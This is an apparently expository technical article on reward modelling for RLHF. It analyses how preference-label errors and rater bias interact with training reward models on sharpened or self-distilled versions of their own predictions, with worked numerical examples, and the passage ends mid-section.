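# Training reward models on sharpened versions of their own predictions: random label errors and rater bias

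## Preference labels, reward models and the ways labels go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of chat assistants use it in place of human judgement because people cannot read every answer that a language model produces during training. People can compare tens of thousands of answers, and a network trained on those comparisons can score the rest. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

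Human preference labels contain mistakes. One proposed remedy, which needs no further human work, is to push the reward model's own prediction about each comparison closer to certainty and train the model on the result, either in place of the human label or mixed with it. Whether this helps depends heavily on how the labels went wrong.

### How people supply the labels

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label that records which answer a rater preferred. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a typical set-up. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model about whatever they liked. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one before continuing, so a typical conversation yielded about four pairs. The workers also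 marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, however strong the preference.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) collected more pairs per sitting. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded every possible pair of those answers, from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. Some designs let raters decline to pick a winner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Raters could call a tie, which the researchers recorded as a label split equally between the two clips, or declare the clips incomparable, in which case the researchers left the pair out.

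### From two scores to a probability

To learn from such labels, a reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about the rater. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Subtract the second answer's score from the first answer's score to get the margin, d, and put the margin through the logistic function:

p = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

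The result, p, is the predicted preference, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, and a margin of 1 corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points. Only the difference between the scores affects p, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction.

Training then adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss small. Write y = 1 if the rater chose the first answer and y = 0 if the rater chose the second:

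loss = −[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

Suppose the model scores the two answers 2.0 and 1.0. The margin is 1 and p is 0.73. If the rater chose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the second, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training pushes the margin in proportion to y − p, which is 0.27 for the expected label and −0.73 for the unexpected one. The unexpected label therefore has the larger effect, whether the rater noticed something the model missed or clicked the wrong answer.

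Suppose ten raters judge this pair and six choose the first answer. The average pull is 0.6 − p, which is zero at p = 0.6, a margin of about 0.41. So the loss is smallest when the model predicts the vote share, and a model that predicted the majority's choice with certainty would have a much higher loss. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general version in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The best fit reproduces the true rate at which raters prefer one answer to another, if some set of scores can produce those rates. If none can (say raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), the best fit gives the nearest set of rates that scores can produce. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) reach a similar result in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They show that if raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model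 assumes, the trained reward model estimates what those raters tend to prefer.

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed rates. For example, among all pairs where it gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, raters choose that answer 70% of the time. The Anthropic researchers found that their helpfulness model was very well calibrated, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Other reward models may be overconfident, so *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies a correction to open-source ones.

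A calibrated reward model's probabilities match how often raters prefer each answer, though, and raters can be wrong. In one of Anthropic's test comparisons, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer is an admission of ignorance, and the other is a fluent explanation that puts the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. The researchers point out that the models had trained only on machine-written text, whereas people wrote both of these answers, which may account for part of the failure.

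Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses an exact formula for the best language model under this penalty, given any reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives each answer a score equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the language model and its probability under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, so the margin between two answers can be calculated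 from the two models' probabilities. This margin goes into the same logistic function and loss used to train a reward model. Because labels enter both methods at the same point, experiments on label errors in DPO are also relevant to reward models.

### Four reasons for a split vote

A user asks why pasta takes longer to cook high in the mountains, and ten raters choose between two answers. Answer A explains in two sentences that air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature and cooks the pasta more slowly. Answer B has five tidy paragraphs with headings and cooking tips, but the fourth claims that water boils at a *higher* temperature at altitude. If the label is meant to record which answer is more helpful and true, the clean label, meaning the one without error, should be A. Four of the ten raters choose B.

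Perhaps they clicked the wrong button. Such errors are random flips, which are as likely to affect the pasta pair as any other. *ROPO* (2024) gives the usual formal version, in which each label has a fixed probability of differing from the clean one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the usual method of adding such errors in an experiment, which is to pick a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the winner with the loser. Christiano and colleagues built random errors into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which capped the predicted preference at 95%.

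Random flips weaken a preference but don't reverse it, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. If everyone prefers A and 20% of labels flip, the data show 80% for A. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) observed this effect in trained models, whose predicted preferences moved closer to 50% as the researchers flipped more labels. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the model had been overconfident.

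The four raters may instead have stopped reading before the fourth paragraph, in which case most of them would have caught B's mistake if it had come first. Errors are input-dependent when their probability depends on the pair being compared. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) lists fatigue and the ambiguity of the task among the causes of annotation errors. The Bradley–Terry model includes a simple form of input-dependent error, since its raters choose the worse answer more often when the two answers are close in quality. Even careful raters can produce many wrong labels this way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from simulated raters of this kind, and 33.6% of the labels disagreed with the noiseless label. Real data surely mix the mechanisms. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates a mixture in which the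 rater's choice depends on the gap in quality, and every definite label then flips with a fixed probability.

A third possibility is that the four raters judged by appearance, since long, well-organised answers look knowledgeable. This is shared rater bias, a consistent preference among many raters for a feature that the label should not measure. This bias is distinctively regular. It recurs in pair after pair, so a reward model can learn it as easily as it learns anything else about good answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers with web links that did not work, although Anthropic had instructed them that lying isn't helpful. The researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking.

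If the mistake in B's fourth paragraph were corrected, so that both answers were true, the vote could well stay at six to four. Some people want a quick reply and others want the cooking tips, and neither group is making an error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted disagreements by cause in two datasets where several people had judged every pair. More than three quarters had to do with things like length, complexity or a vague prompt, and the researchers attributed most disagreement to individual taste. Earlier work had found that raters tend to prefer long answers overall, while Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. Both can be true of one dataset, and how much of the overall preference for long answers counts as bias depends on what the label is for.

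More votes per pair would help to separate the causes, up to a point. If 20% of labels flip at random, the majority of five raters is wrong only about 6% of the time. If B's buried mistake fools 60% of raters, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of a hundred is almost always wrong. The same holds for a bias that most raters share. Where raters legitimately differ in taste, extra votes only give a more exact measure of the split. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging with Confidence* that most datasets have too few raters per pair to reliably estimate the share who prefer each response, and they used an AI model to generate the missing judgements.

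Votes also don't record the raters' reasons. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an error as a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, so the researchers had to collect reasons to find the errors. Their annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and then assessed whether the explanations were valid. GPT-4 was the best of the automatic methods at telling errors from valid variation, but it did worse than people.

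Clean labels are therefore scarce. Researchers know which labels are clean when trusted judges have checked them or when the researchers added the errors themselves. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) follows the standard design for added errors, training on corrupted labels and testing on uncorrupted ones. When the errors are added to a human dataset, the "clean" labels are just the original ones, including any mistakes and biases of the original raters.

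### When 60% is the right answer

Li and colleagues define the preference probability of a pair as the chance that a randomly chosen person from some population prefers one particular answer. A probability of 60% therefore means that 60% of that population prefers that answer, and a dataset that keeps only the majority's choice loses the fact that 40% disagreed. A reward model can instead train on the share itself, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls a soft preference label. But the share doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a Van Gogh painting. The data show 50% if half the viewers find it peaceful and half find it sad, and also if every viewer feels torn.

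Other arguments favor the single winner. Rafailov and colleagues remark that nobody wants a language model to assert a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. The probability also hardly matters for some uses, such as having a language model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, which only requires ranking the answers correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that reward models should prioritize correct ranking over calibrated probabilities.

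"The correct target" therefore has two meanings, and the pasta pair shows why the difference matters. A wins 60% of the labels whether or not B contains the mistake. If it does, the correct target is 100% for A, and the 60% understates it. If the mistake is repaired, 60% correctly describes the raters, and a target of 100% would be a new error that no rater made.

The size of the margin doesn't reveal which case is which either. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard Bradley–Terry reward models give smaller margins to pairs on which raters strongly disagree. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, the models scored 0.46 and 0.48 on the two datasets, and training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not help. The proof that the loss recovers vote shares doesn't rule out this result, because it concerns the best possible fit, and these models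 learned from datasets of only 10,000 and 12,000 pairs.

When a reward model scores the pasta pair, it uses what it learned about similar answers from thousands of other labels. If the mistakes in those labels were random, they will have partly cancelled out, and the model's prediction may be better than the single label from a hurried rater. If most of the raters mistook length for quality, the prediction favours B too. Training the model on a more confident version of its own prediction could therefore remove the raters' mistakes or reinforce them.

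## How a sharpened target is built and what it does

A trained reward model gives a predicted preference for every pair in its own training data, including the pairs whose labels are wrong. Sharpening turns those predictions into new training targets. One round goes as follows:

1. Train the reward model on the human labels in the usual way.
2. Run it over the preference pairs and record the predicted preference, p, for each.
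3. Move each p towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, to get the sharpened target, q.
4. Store q as a plain number, so that later changes to the model leave it alone.
5. Train the model again with the usual loss, with q in the place of the human label y.
6. Stop, or return to step 2 with the new model.

This is a form of self-training, in which a model is trained on labels that it or an earlier copy of it produced. Without step 4, training could lower the loss by moving the target as well as the prediction. The usual sharpening formula comes from *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which trains an image classifier and also computes no gradients through its guessed labels.

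Versions differ in how often they return to step 2. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, finish training before they relabel anything. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, compute new targets for every mini-batch, the small group of examples used in a single training step. The two schedules can produce different rankings.

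### One pair on its own

Berthelot and colleagues raise each class probability to the power 1/T and then rescale the results so that they sum to one. A preference pair has only two classes, so the formula is short:

q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

T is the sharpening temperature, a number below 1. At T = 0.5 the formula squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A prediction of 60% becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Lower temperatures sharpen the prediction more, and as T approaches 0 the target becomes a hard label of 0 or 1.

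| Predicted preference p | Target at T = 0.5 | Target at T = 0.25 | Target as T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |
| 73% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.98% | 100% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Since p = σ(d), the odds p / (1 − p) equal e^d. Raising them to the power 1/T gives e^(d/T), and these are the odds of the sharpened target. So

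q = σ(d/T)

and all that sharpening does to a pair is divide its margin by T. At T = 0.5 it doubles the margin.

As with a human label, training pushes the margin in proportion to the target minus the prediction, which is now

q − p = σ(d/T) − σ(d)

If d is positive, d/T is larger than d and the margin grows. If d is negative, the margin falls further below zero. At d = 0 the push is zero, but this equilibrium is unstable because any small deviation from it grows. At T = 0.5, the push is 0.025 for a margin of 0.1, peaks at about 0.15 for a margin just above 1, and drops to 0.045 for a margin of 3. Pairs on which the model is moderately confident therefore have the most influence on training.

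When a pair is treated alone, sharpening therefore never changes which answer the model favors. Suppose a reward model gives the short, correct answer A in the pasta pair a 45% chance of being preferred, and fits each round of sharpened targets perfectly at T = 0.5. Its prediction falls from 45% to 40%, 31%, 17% and 4%. The model is now 96% confident in the answer with the mistake, though it has received no new evidence about pasta. This is self-confirmation, in which a model's wrong prediction becomes its target and so grows more confident. If the model had started at 55%, the same four rounds would have raised its prediction to 96%.

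### Refitting a linear reward model only rescales it

A reward model scores thousands of pairs with one set of weights, but in the simplest case the pairs do not correct each other. This follows from the formulas alone.

In a linear reward model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. The margin of a pair is w · x, where w is the list of weights and x lists the differences between the two answers' features. The sharpened target for each pair is σ(w · x / T). A model with weights w/T predicts every target exactly, so no other weights can fit better. If the training pairs vary in every direction of the feature space, w/T is the only best fit, and refitting divides each of the old weights by T.

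Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for an explanation and deducts 1.1 points for a spelling mistake. An answer with an explanation and a spelling mistake then loses by 0.1 to an answer with neither. Refitting the model at T = 0.5 doubles both weights, to 2 and −2.2, so the explained answer now loses by 0.2. If flipped labels had inflated the weight on spelling, refitting would preserve their whole effect. A shared rater bias towards length would also survive, because the weight on length relative to accuracy would not change.

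If the first fit averaged out many random label flips, its predictions may agree with the clean labels more often than the human labels did. But a model trained on these better labels still ranks every pair the same way the first model did, so its rankings are no more accurate.

The result partly extends beyond linear models. A typical reward model is a language model with one linear layer on top that produces the score, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes. Multiplying that layer's weights by 1/T multiplies every margin by 1/T. So even a very large network has a setting of its weights that fits all the sharpened targets perfectly and changes no ranking. Other settings may fit the training pairs equally well and rank new answers differently, but the sharpened targets give no reason to prefer them.

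Rescaling still has side effects. Doubling the scores turns a calibrated prediction of 73% into 88%, even though raters agree no more than before. When the scores are then used to train a language model, doubling them has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the original model.

### What it takes to change a ranking

Sharpening can therefore correct errors only if the refit produces weights other than w/T. Stopping training early is one way to do this. Suppose the spelling example has eleven training pairs. In ten of them, only the first answer has an explanation, so the margin is 1. In the eleventh, the first answer has both an explanation and a spelling mistake, and the margin is −0.1. In one step of gradient descent on the summed loss, each of the ten easy pairs raises the weight on explanations by 0.15 times the step size, while the eleventh lowers both weights by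 only 0.025 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are about 1.147 and −1.102. The eleventh pair's margin is now about +0.04, so the explained answer scores higher.

This happened because the pairs share parameters. Trained alone, the eleventh pair would have moved further below zero. Whether the flip lasts depends on when the trainer recomputes the targets. If training continues on the same fixed targets, the weights go on to 2 and −2.2 and the flip is reversed. If the trainer computes fresh targets right after the first step, the eleventh pair's new target is above 50% and the flip lasts. The flip is a correction only if the newly preferred answer is the better one, and the ten easy pairs would have caused the same flip if the spelling mistake had been in a drug dose.

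Regularisation can have a similar effect. If we keep the eleven pairs and the targets for T = 0.5 but add a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights, the best fit has weights of about 1.73 and −1.38, and the eleventh margin is +0.35. The penalty shrinks the weight on spelling more because only one pair depends on it. Sharpening contributes little to the flip, since with unsharpened targets (T = 1) and the same penalty, the weights are about 0.92 and −0.73, almost the same ratio, and the eleventh pair flips as well. Sharpening does make the weights larger, which offsets the shrinkage that would otherwise build up from round to round.

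The rescaling result also no longer holds if predictions are averaged before sharpening. If one reward model gives the first answer an 88% chance of being better and another gives it 38%, the average is 63%, so the sharpened target is above 50% even though the second model's prediction was below it. Berthelot and colleagues average a classifier's predictions over two altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped versions, before they sharpen. With 250 labelled images, their error rate was 11.8% using two copies and 17.1% using one. Averaging over paraphrases of the two answers might work similarly for preference pairs, provided that a paraphrase never changes which answer is better.

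Hard labels assign a target of 1 to both a pair with a margin of 0.1 and a pair with a margin of 5, so the targets no longer show how the old model weighed one feature against another. Refitting can therefore produce different weights and rank new pairs differently. On the training pairs, however, a linear model trained to the end on cross-entropy loss still reproduces its own hard labels, because scaling up its old weights can fit those labels arbitrarily closely. Das and colleagues prove that hard labels can raise accuracy for a different kind of linear classifier. Its weights are an average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so it does not necessarily reproduce every label it is trained on.

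### Mixing the human labels back in

So far the human labels have dropped out after the first fit. A cautious trainer might keep them and let the model's prediction supply only part of the target. Let m be the share of raters who chose the first answer, and let λ, the mixing weight, be the share of the target that comes from the model:

target = (1 − λ)m + λq

For a pair treated alone, training stops changing the prediction where it equals the target, that is, where p = (1 − λ)m + λq. The number of such points depends on how λ compares with T. This is also a derivation, based on slopes.

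When the prediction p rises a little, the sharpened prediction q rises (1/T) · q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)] times as much. Sharpening never moves a prediction closer to 50%, so q(1 − q) is at most p(1 − p). This means q rises at most 1/T times as fast as p, and the whole target rises at most λ/T times as fast. The target is at or above the prediction at p = 0 and at or below it at p = 1, so the two are equal at some value of p, which is a resting point. If λ is no larger than T, the target never rises faster than the prediction, and there is only one resting point.

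That resting point lies on the side of the majority and further from 50% than the vote share. At T = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, a 60% vote for the first answer leads to a prediction of about 70%, whatever the model initially predicted. Mixtures in this range always strengthen the majority's verdict, which helps if the minority clicked the wrong button and does harm if the majority missed a subtle mistake in the answer it chose.

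If λ is larger than T, the target can rise faster than the prediction around p = 50%, and several resting points become possible. Take T = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and m = 0.6, the vote on the pasta pair. The condition is

p = 0.12 + 0.8 · p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

and it has three solutions, at about 0.14, 0.47 and 0.91. The outer two are stable and the middle one is not. A model that starts at 50% moves through 52%, 55%, 60% and 68% on its way to 91%. A model that starts at 45% moves through 44%, 43%, 40% and 37% on its way to 14%. Both have the same ten votes in their targets, six of them for A. The starting guess decides, and a reward model that had picked up a mild taste for tidy, five-paragraph answers could easily start at 45%. If answer B contains no mistake and the votes reflect nothing but taste, the correct figure is 60% and both models end up wrong.

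The human labels have little influence even when the vote is much more lopsided than 60%. At T = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, the model has three resting points for any vote share between about 12% and 88%. If 85% of raters choose the first answer, a model that initially gives that answer a probability below about 35% still settles at 25%.

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so m is either 0 or 1 and the label adds its full weight of 1 − λ to one answer. At T = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, this is enough to make the model converge on an isolated pair's label from any starting prediction, even if the label is wrong. The model can continue to favour the other answer only if λ exceeds about 0.83. At λ = 0.9, a model that starts by giving the labelled answer less than about 43% settles at 12%, while one that starts above that point converges on the label. A λ high enough for the model to override wrong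 labels therefore also allows it to override correct ones when its prediction is wrong.

### Where the method came from

Sharpening comes from work on a different problem, in which some examples had no labels but the existing labels were mostly correct. In the mid-2000s, *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, by Grandvalet and Bengio, proposed training classifiers on unlabelled examples by adding a penalty on the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero at certainty and highest at an even split. For a preference pair, this penalty pushes the margin by p(1 − p)d, which always has the sign of d. When T is just below 1, the sharpening push σ(d/T) − σ(d) is approximately (1/T − 1) times that amount, so mild sharpening is entropy minimisation with a small weight.

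Grandvalet and Bengio pointed out that older self-training methods amount to their penalty with a weight of 1, and they expected smaller weights to work better. They also said that unlabelled examples are informative when the classes are well separated. On simulated data drawn from two overlapping clouds of points, their method averaged 14.1% errors, compared with 14.9% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled points. They then moved the true boundary so that it cut through the middle of each cloud. The penalty could easily have done harm there, but they chose its weight by testing on held-out labelled examples and arrived at a value close to zero. This safeguard depends on having labels that follow the true boundary.

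*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) took a simpler approach, treating the most probable class as the true label, which is the T → 0 case. Lee described this as effectively equivalent to the entropy penalty. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) uses the term "self-sharpening" for methods in which a single model labels a single view of each example.

Reed and colleagues introduced the mixture of given label and model prediction to deal with wrong labels. They tried both unsharpened and hard predictions. On handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels, the best mixing weight λ was 0.2 for hard predictions and 0.05 for unsharpened ones. Even with λ = 0.2, a label of 1 keeps the target at 0.8 or above, so no target crossed 50%, and any recovery from wrong labels had to come through shared parameters. Hard predictions helped considerably on the digits and unsharpened ones only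 slightly. In recognising emotions from photographs of faces, ordinary training scored 85.3%, hard predictions 86.8% and unsharpened ones 85.6%. Reed and colleagues wrote down a temperature that covers everything between unsharpened and hard predictions (theirs multiplies the scores, so it is the inverse of T here), but tested only the two ends. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels risks "a delusional agent".

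Their unsharpened version is mathematically equivalent to the entropy penalty, but only if gradients pass through the target. When the target is held fixed, as in step 4, an unsharpened prediction adds nothing to the gradient, because σ(d) − σ(d) is zero. The prediction for a pair considered alone then settles at the raters' vote share for any λ below 1. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) presents a method for reward models that also updates the labels with unsharpened predictions.

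Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015) used the squaring formula without any labels in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*. They sorted images and news stories into clusters by training a network on its own cluster probabilities, which they squared, divided by the size of each cluster and rescaled. If two clusters are equally large, the division cancels out and the result is sharpening at T = 0.5. The same would happen with preference pairs whose answers come in random order. Xie and colleagues called their procedure a form of self-training and observed that learning from confident assignments improved the less confident ones, much as the ten easy pairs moved the eleventh.

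Berthelot and colleagues then made the temperature adjustable, though they kept it at 0.5 throughout their main experiments. When they switched sharpening off, the error rate rose from 11.8% to 27.8% with 250 labelled images, and from 6.0% to 10.6% with 4,000. That is a large effect for an operation that only widens margins, but their method also uses averaging, regularisation and human labels. They did not deliberately add wrong labels, so the experiment shows that sharpening can help to supply missing labels but gives little evidence on whether it can correct wrong ones.

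Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, adapted the recipe to datasets with wrong labels. They train two networks and use each one's losses to estimate which labels are clean for the other. A label that is probably clean gets a high weight in the target, and one that is probably wrong is dropped. Using two networks is meant to avoid self-confirmation, in which a single network keeps treating wrong labels it has already fitted as clean. DivideMix mixes the label and prediction before sharpening, the reverse of the order above. For a pair treated alone, λ no larger than T still guarantees a single resting point, because the target still rises at most λ/T times as fast as the prediction. When λ is larger than T, mixing first gives more extreme results. With the pasta pair's numbers and λ fixed at 0.8, the stable points move from 0.14 and 0.91 to about 0.03 and 0.99.

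### Label smoothing pushes the other way

A more common treatment for wrong labels makes the targets less certain. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − α and a label of 0 with α, where α is a small number such as 0.1. Wang and colleagues write the loss for a preference pair as

loss = −[ (1 − α) · ln p + α · ln(1 − p) ]

with p as the predicted preference for the answer that the rater chose. At α = 0.1, training pulls p towards 90% and the margin towards ln 9, or about 2.2. Once the margin is past that point, training pulls it back.

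Suppose the rater clicked the wrong button and the model gives the chosen answer a probability of only 5%. A smoothed target of 90% still pulls the model strongly towards the mistake, though slightly less than a target of 100% would. The sharpened target at T = 0.5 is 0.3%, and the mistake has no influence. The target is also 0.3% if the rater was right and the model wrong, so the model learns nothing from the rater's correct choice.

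Wang and colleagues found that softer targets helped even where labels seemed reliable. They trained a reward model on the tenth of their data in which ten earlier reward models gave the chosen answer the largest average margin over the rejected one. With ordinary labels, the training loss fell quickly to zero, and they concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. Soft labels kept the loss from reaching zero and improved performance markedly. Sharpened targets for these pairs would be very close to ordinary labels, so they would not give the same protection. For the rest of the data, they proposed flipping labels that contradicted the ten models' average prediction and smoothing the labels of pairs with margins near zero, whereas sharpening would have pushed the targets for those near-zero pairs towards certainty.

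Both treatments use the same formula with different settings. As T grows without limit, d/T approaches zero and q approaches 50% for every pair, whatever the model predicts. The mixed target then becomes (1 − λ)m + λ/2, which is label smoothing with α = λ/2. Because λ can never exceed such a large T, each pair has only one resting point, always on the raters' side.

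## When theory says self-training removes random flips

A reward model can pool single labels from similar pairs, much as a majority vote pools several raters' labels for one pair. Suppose a dataset contains five pairs much like the pasta pair, and the short answer is better in all of them. With 20% random flips, a model that gives all five pairs the majority label is wrong 5.8% of the time, so it is more accurate than the labels it learned from. With 40% random flips, pooling five pairs lowers the error only to 32%, and pooling 25 lowers it to 15%.

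As with votes on a single pair, pooling works only if the errors are independent. The pairs must also be alike in what makes one answer better than the other. If the long answer is better in a sixth pair that otherwise looks the same, pooling overrides a correct label.

Pooling labels doesn't by itself justify a second round of training. If a model gives all five pairs their majority label, a second model trained on its predictions will give them that label too. A second round can help if each prediction draws on a different, overlapping group of pairs. Suppose the pairs are ordered by similarity, and the model predicts for each pair the majority label among that pair and the two on either side. Nine neighbouring labels are right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right, and all the labels beyond them are right. The first round gets the fourth and fifth pairs wrong, although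 the fourth had a correct label. A second round, trained on the first round's predictions, gets all nine right because each prediction now depends indirectly on labels up to four places away.

### Ordinary training already averages out many flips

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of the pooling argument that involves no self-training. It assumes that a language model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters on a sphere, and that which answer is better depends on the cluster. Each label flips with probability ε, and training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. The proof covers DPO and several related losses.

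Let N be the number of labels, k the number of dimensions, and γ a measure of how tight the clusters are. If ε is below 50% by at least a constant times ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(ln N / N), then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most a constant times

exp(−kγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

With 4,096 dimensions, as in some Llama models, and γ = 0.2, the exponential in this bound is below one in a million. At γ = 0.05 it is 0.37, which guarantees very little. The flip rate does not appear in the bound and affects only how many labels the theorem requires. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% shrinks its gap to 50% from 30 points to 10, so the theorem requires roughly nine times as many labels.

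Im and Li checked their assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B with Anthropic's persona datasets. The representations had almost equal lengths, and their cosine similarity to their group's mean averaged 0.96. These datasets probably fit the assumptions much better than comparisons between two long answers would. But where the assumptions hold, an ordinary first fit ranks nearly every new pair correctly, so self-training can correct few errors.

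### Self-distillation reduces noise by shrinking weights

Self-distillation trains a second model, with the same architecture as the first, on the first model's predicted probabilities. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) analyse it using the mixed target from the previous section, where λ is the weight on the model's predictions, but they don't sharpen those predictions.

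They begin with linear regression, where the label is a number equal to the true value plus random noise with mean zero. Both models minimise squared error plus the same penalty on large weights. The effect is easiest to see one direction of the feature space at a time. Let c be the strength of the penalty divided by the amount of variation in the training data along that direction. The first fit shrinks the true weight to 1/(1 + c) of its size, apart from noise. The second fit multiplies the first model's weight by

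1 − λc/(1 + c)

A second fit with λ = 1 keeps 91% of the weight in a direction that the data cover well (c = 0.1), but only 20% in a poorly covered direction (c = 4). Noise does the most damage in poorly covered directions, so shrinking the weight there reduces the variance, the part of the error that comes from noise. It also shrinks the real signal, which raises the bias. The theorem states that as λ goes from 0 to 1, the variance falls and the bias grows.

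The best λ increases with the noise and can exceed 1, which gives the human label a negative weight. If the first model predicts 70% and λ is 1.5, a label of 1 gives a target of 55% and a label of 0 gives a target of 105%. Das and Sanghavi call this "anti-learning". It can help because the first model has already fit some of the noise in each label, and the negative weight subtracts part of that noise. They also trained image classifiers with cross-entropy loss after corrupting 30% or 50% of the labels, and values of λ above 1 did best on several datasets. Training only on the first model's predictions (λ = 1) brought no gain with clean labels and larger gains as the corruption increased.

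A stronger penalty in the first fit might have reduced the error just as much. With a single feature, self-distillation can only correct for a badly chosen penalty. For example, if the true weight is 1, the noise variance is 3 and the penalty is 1, scaled so that c is also 1, the first model's expected squared error is 1.0. Self-distillation with λ = 1 lowers it to 0.75, and so does tripling the penalty and skipping the second fit.

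With several features, self-distillation can do more, because it shrinks the well-covered and poorly covered directions in different proportions from a plain penalty. Das and Sanghavi prove that the best self-distillation beats the best penalty if, for example, the true weights are largest in the directions where the data vary most. They also prove that in some cases self-distillation brings no improvement at any noise level.

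Their classification result is closer to reward models. It covers cross-entropy loss, randomly flipped labels and a second model trained only on the first one's unsharpened predictions. It relies on the strong assumptions that examples from different classes have nothing in common (their feature vectors are at right angles) and that any two training examples from the same class are equally similar. For one choice of penalty, if between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels are wrong, the second model classifies every example correctly while the first misclassifies all the examples with flipped labels. At lower flip rates, the first model can already classify every example correctly, so the second can't improve on it. Close to 50%, both models fail.

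For a very large dataset with 40% flips, a similarity of 0.1 and a penalty in the permitted range, solving the equations gives a first model that assigns the true class a probability of 69% on correctly labelled examples and 47% on flipped ones. The second model assigns it 62% and 57%, because refitting pulls each prediction towards the average for its class, which moves the flipped examples above 50%. Sharpening the first model's predictions at T = 0.5 before the refit gives 71% and 62%, so in this setting sharpened targets also correct the flips, and with more confidence. The correction depends on the penalty, because without it the second fit would only rescale the first.

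Das and Sanghavi state the theorem for the whole population, arguing that accuracy on training data and on new data coincide as the dataset grows. I read it more narrowly, as a result about cleaning labels. In the proof, the first model's errors are all on training examples with flipped labels, which it has partly memorised. A new example has no flipped label to memorise. If it is as similar to its class as the training examples are to each other, the first model in the calculation above already gives the correct label a probability of about 60%, and so classifies it correctly. A reward model has to score new answers, so its users could gain much less than the theorem suggests.

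### Retraining on hard labels

Das and colleagues prove that retraining improves accuracy on new examples. They assume two classes separated by a gap, with labels that flip independently with probability ε. Their classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, and retraining recomputes this average using the classifier's predicted labels.

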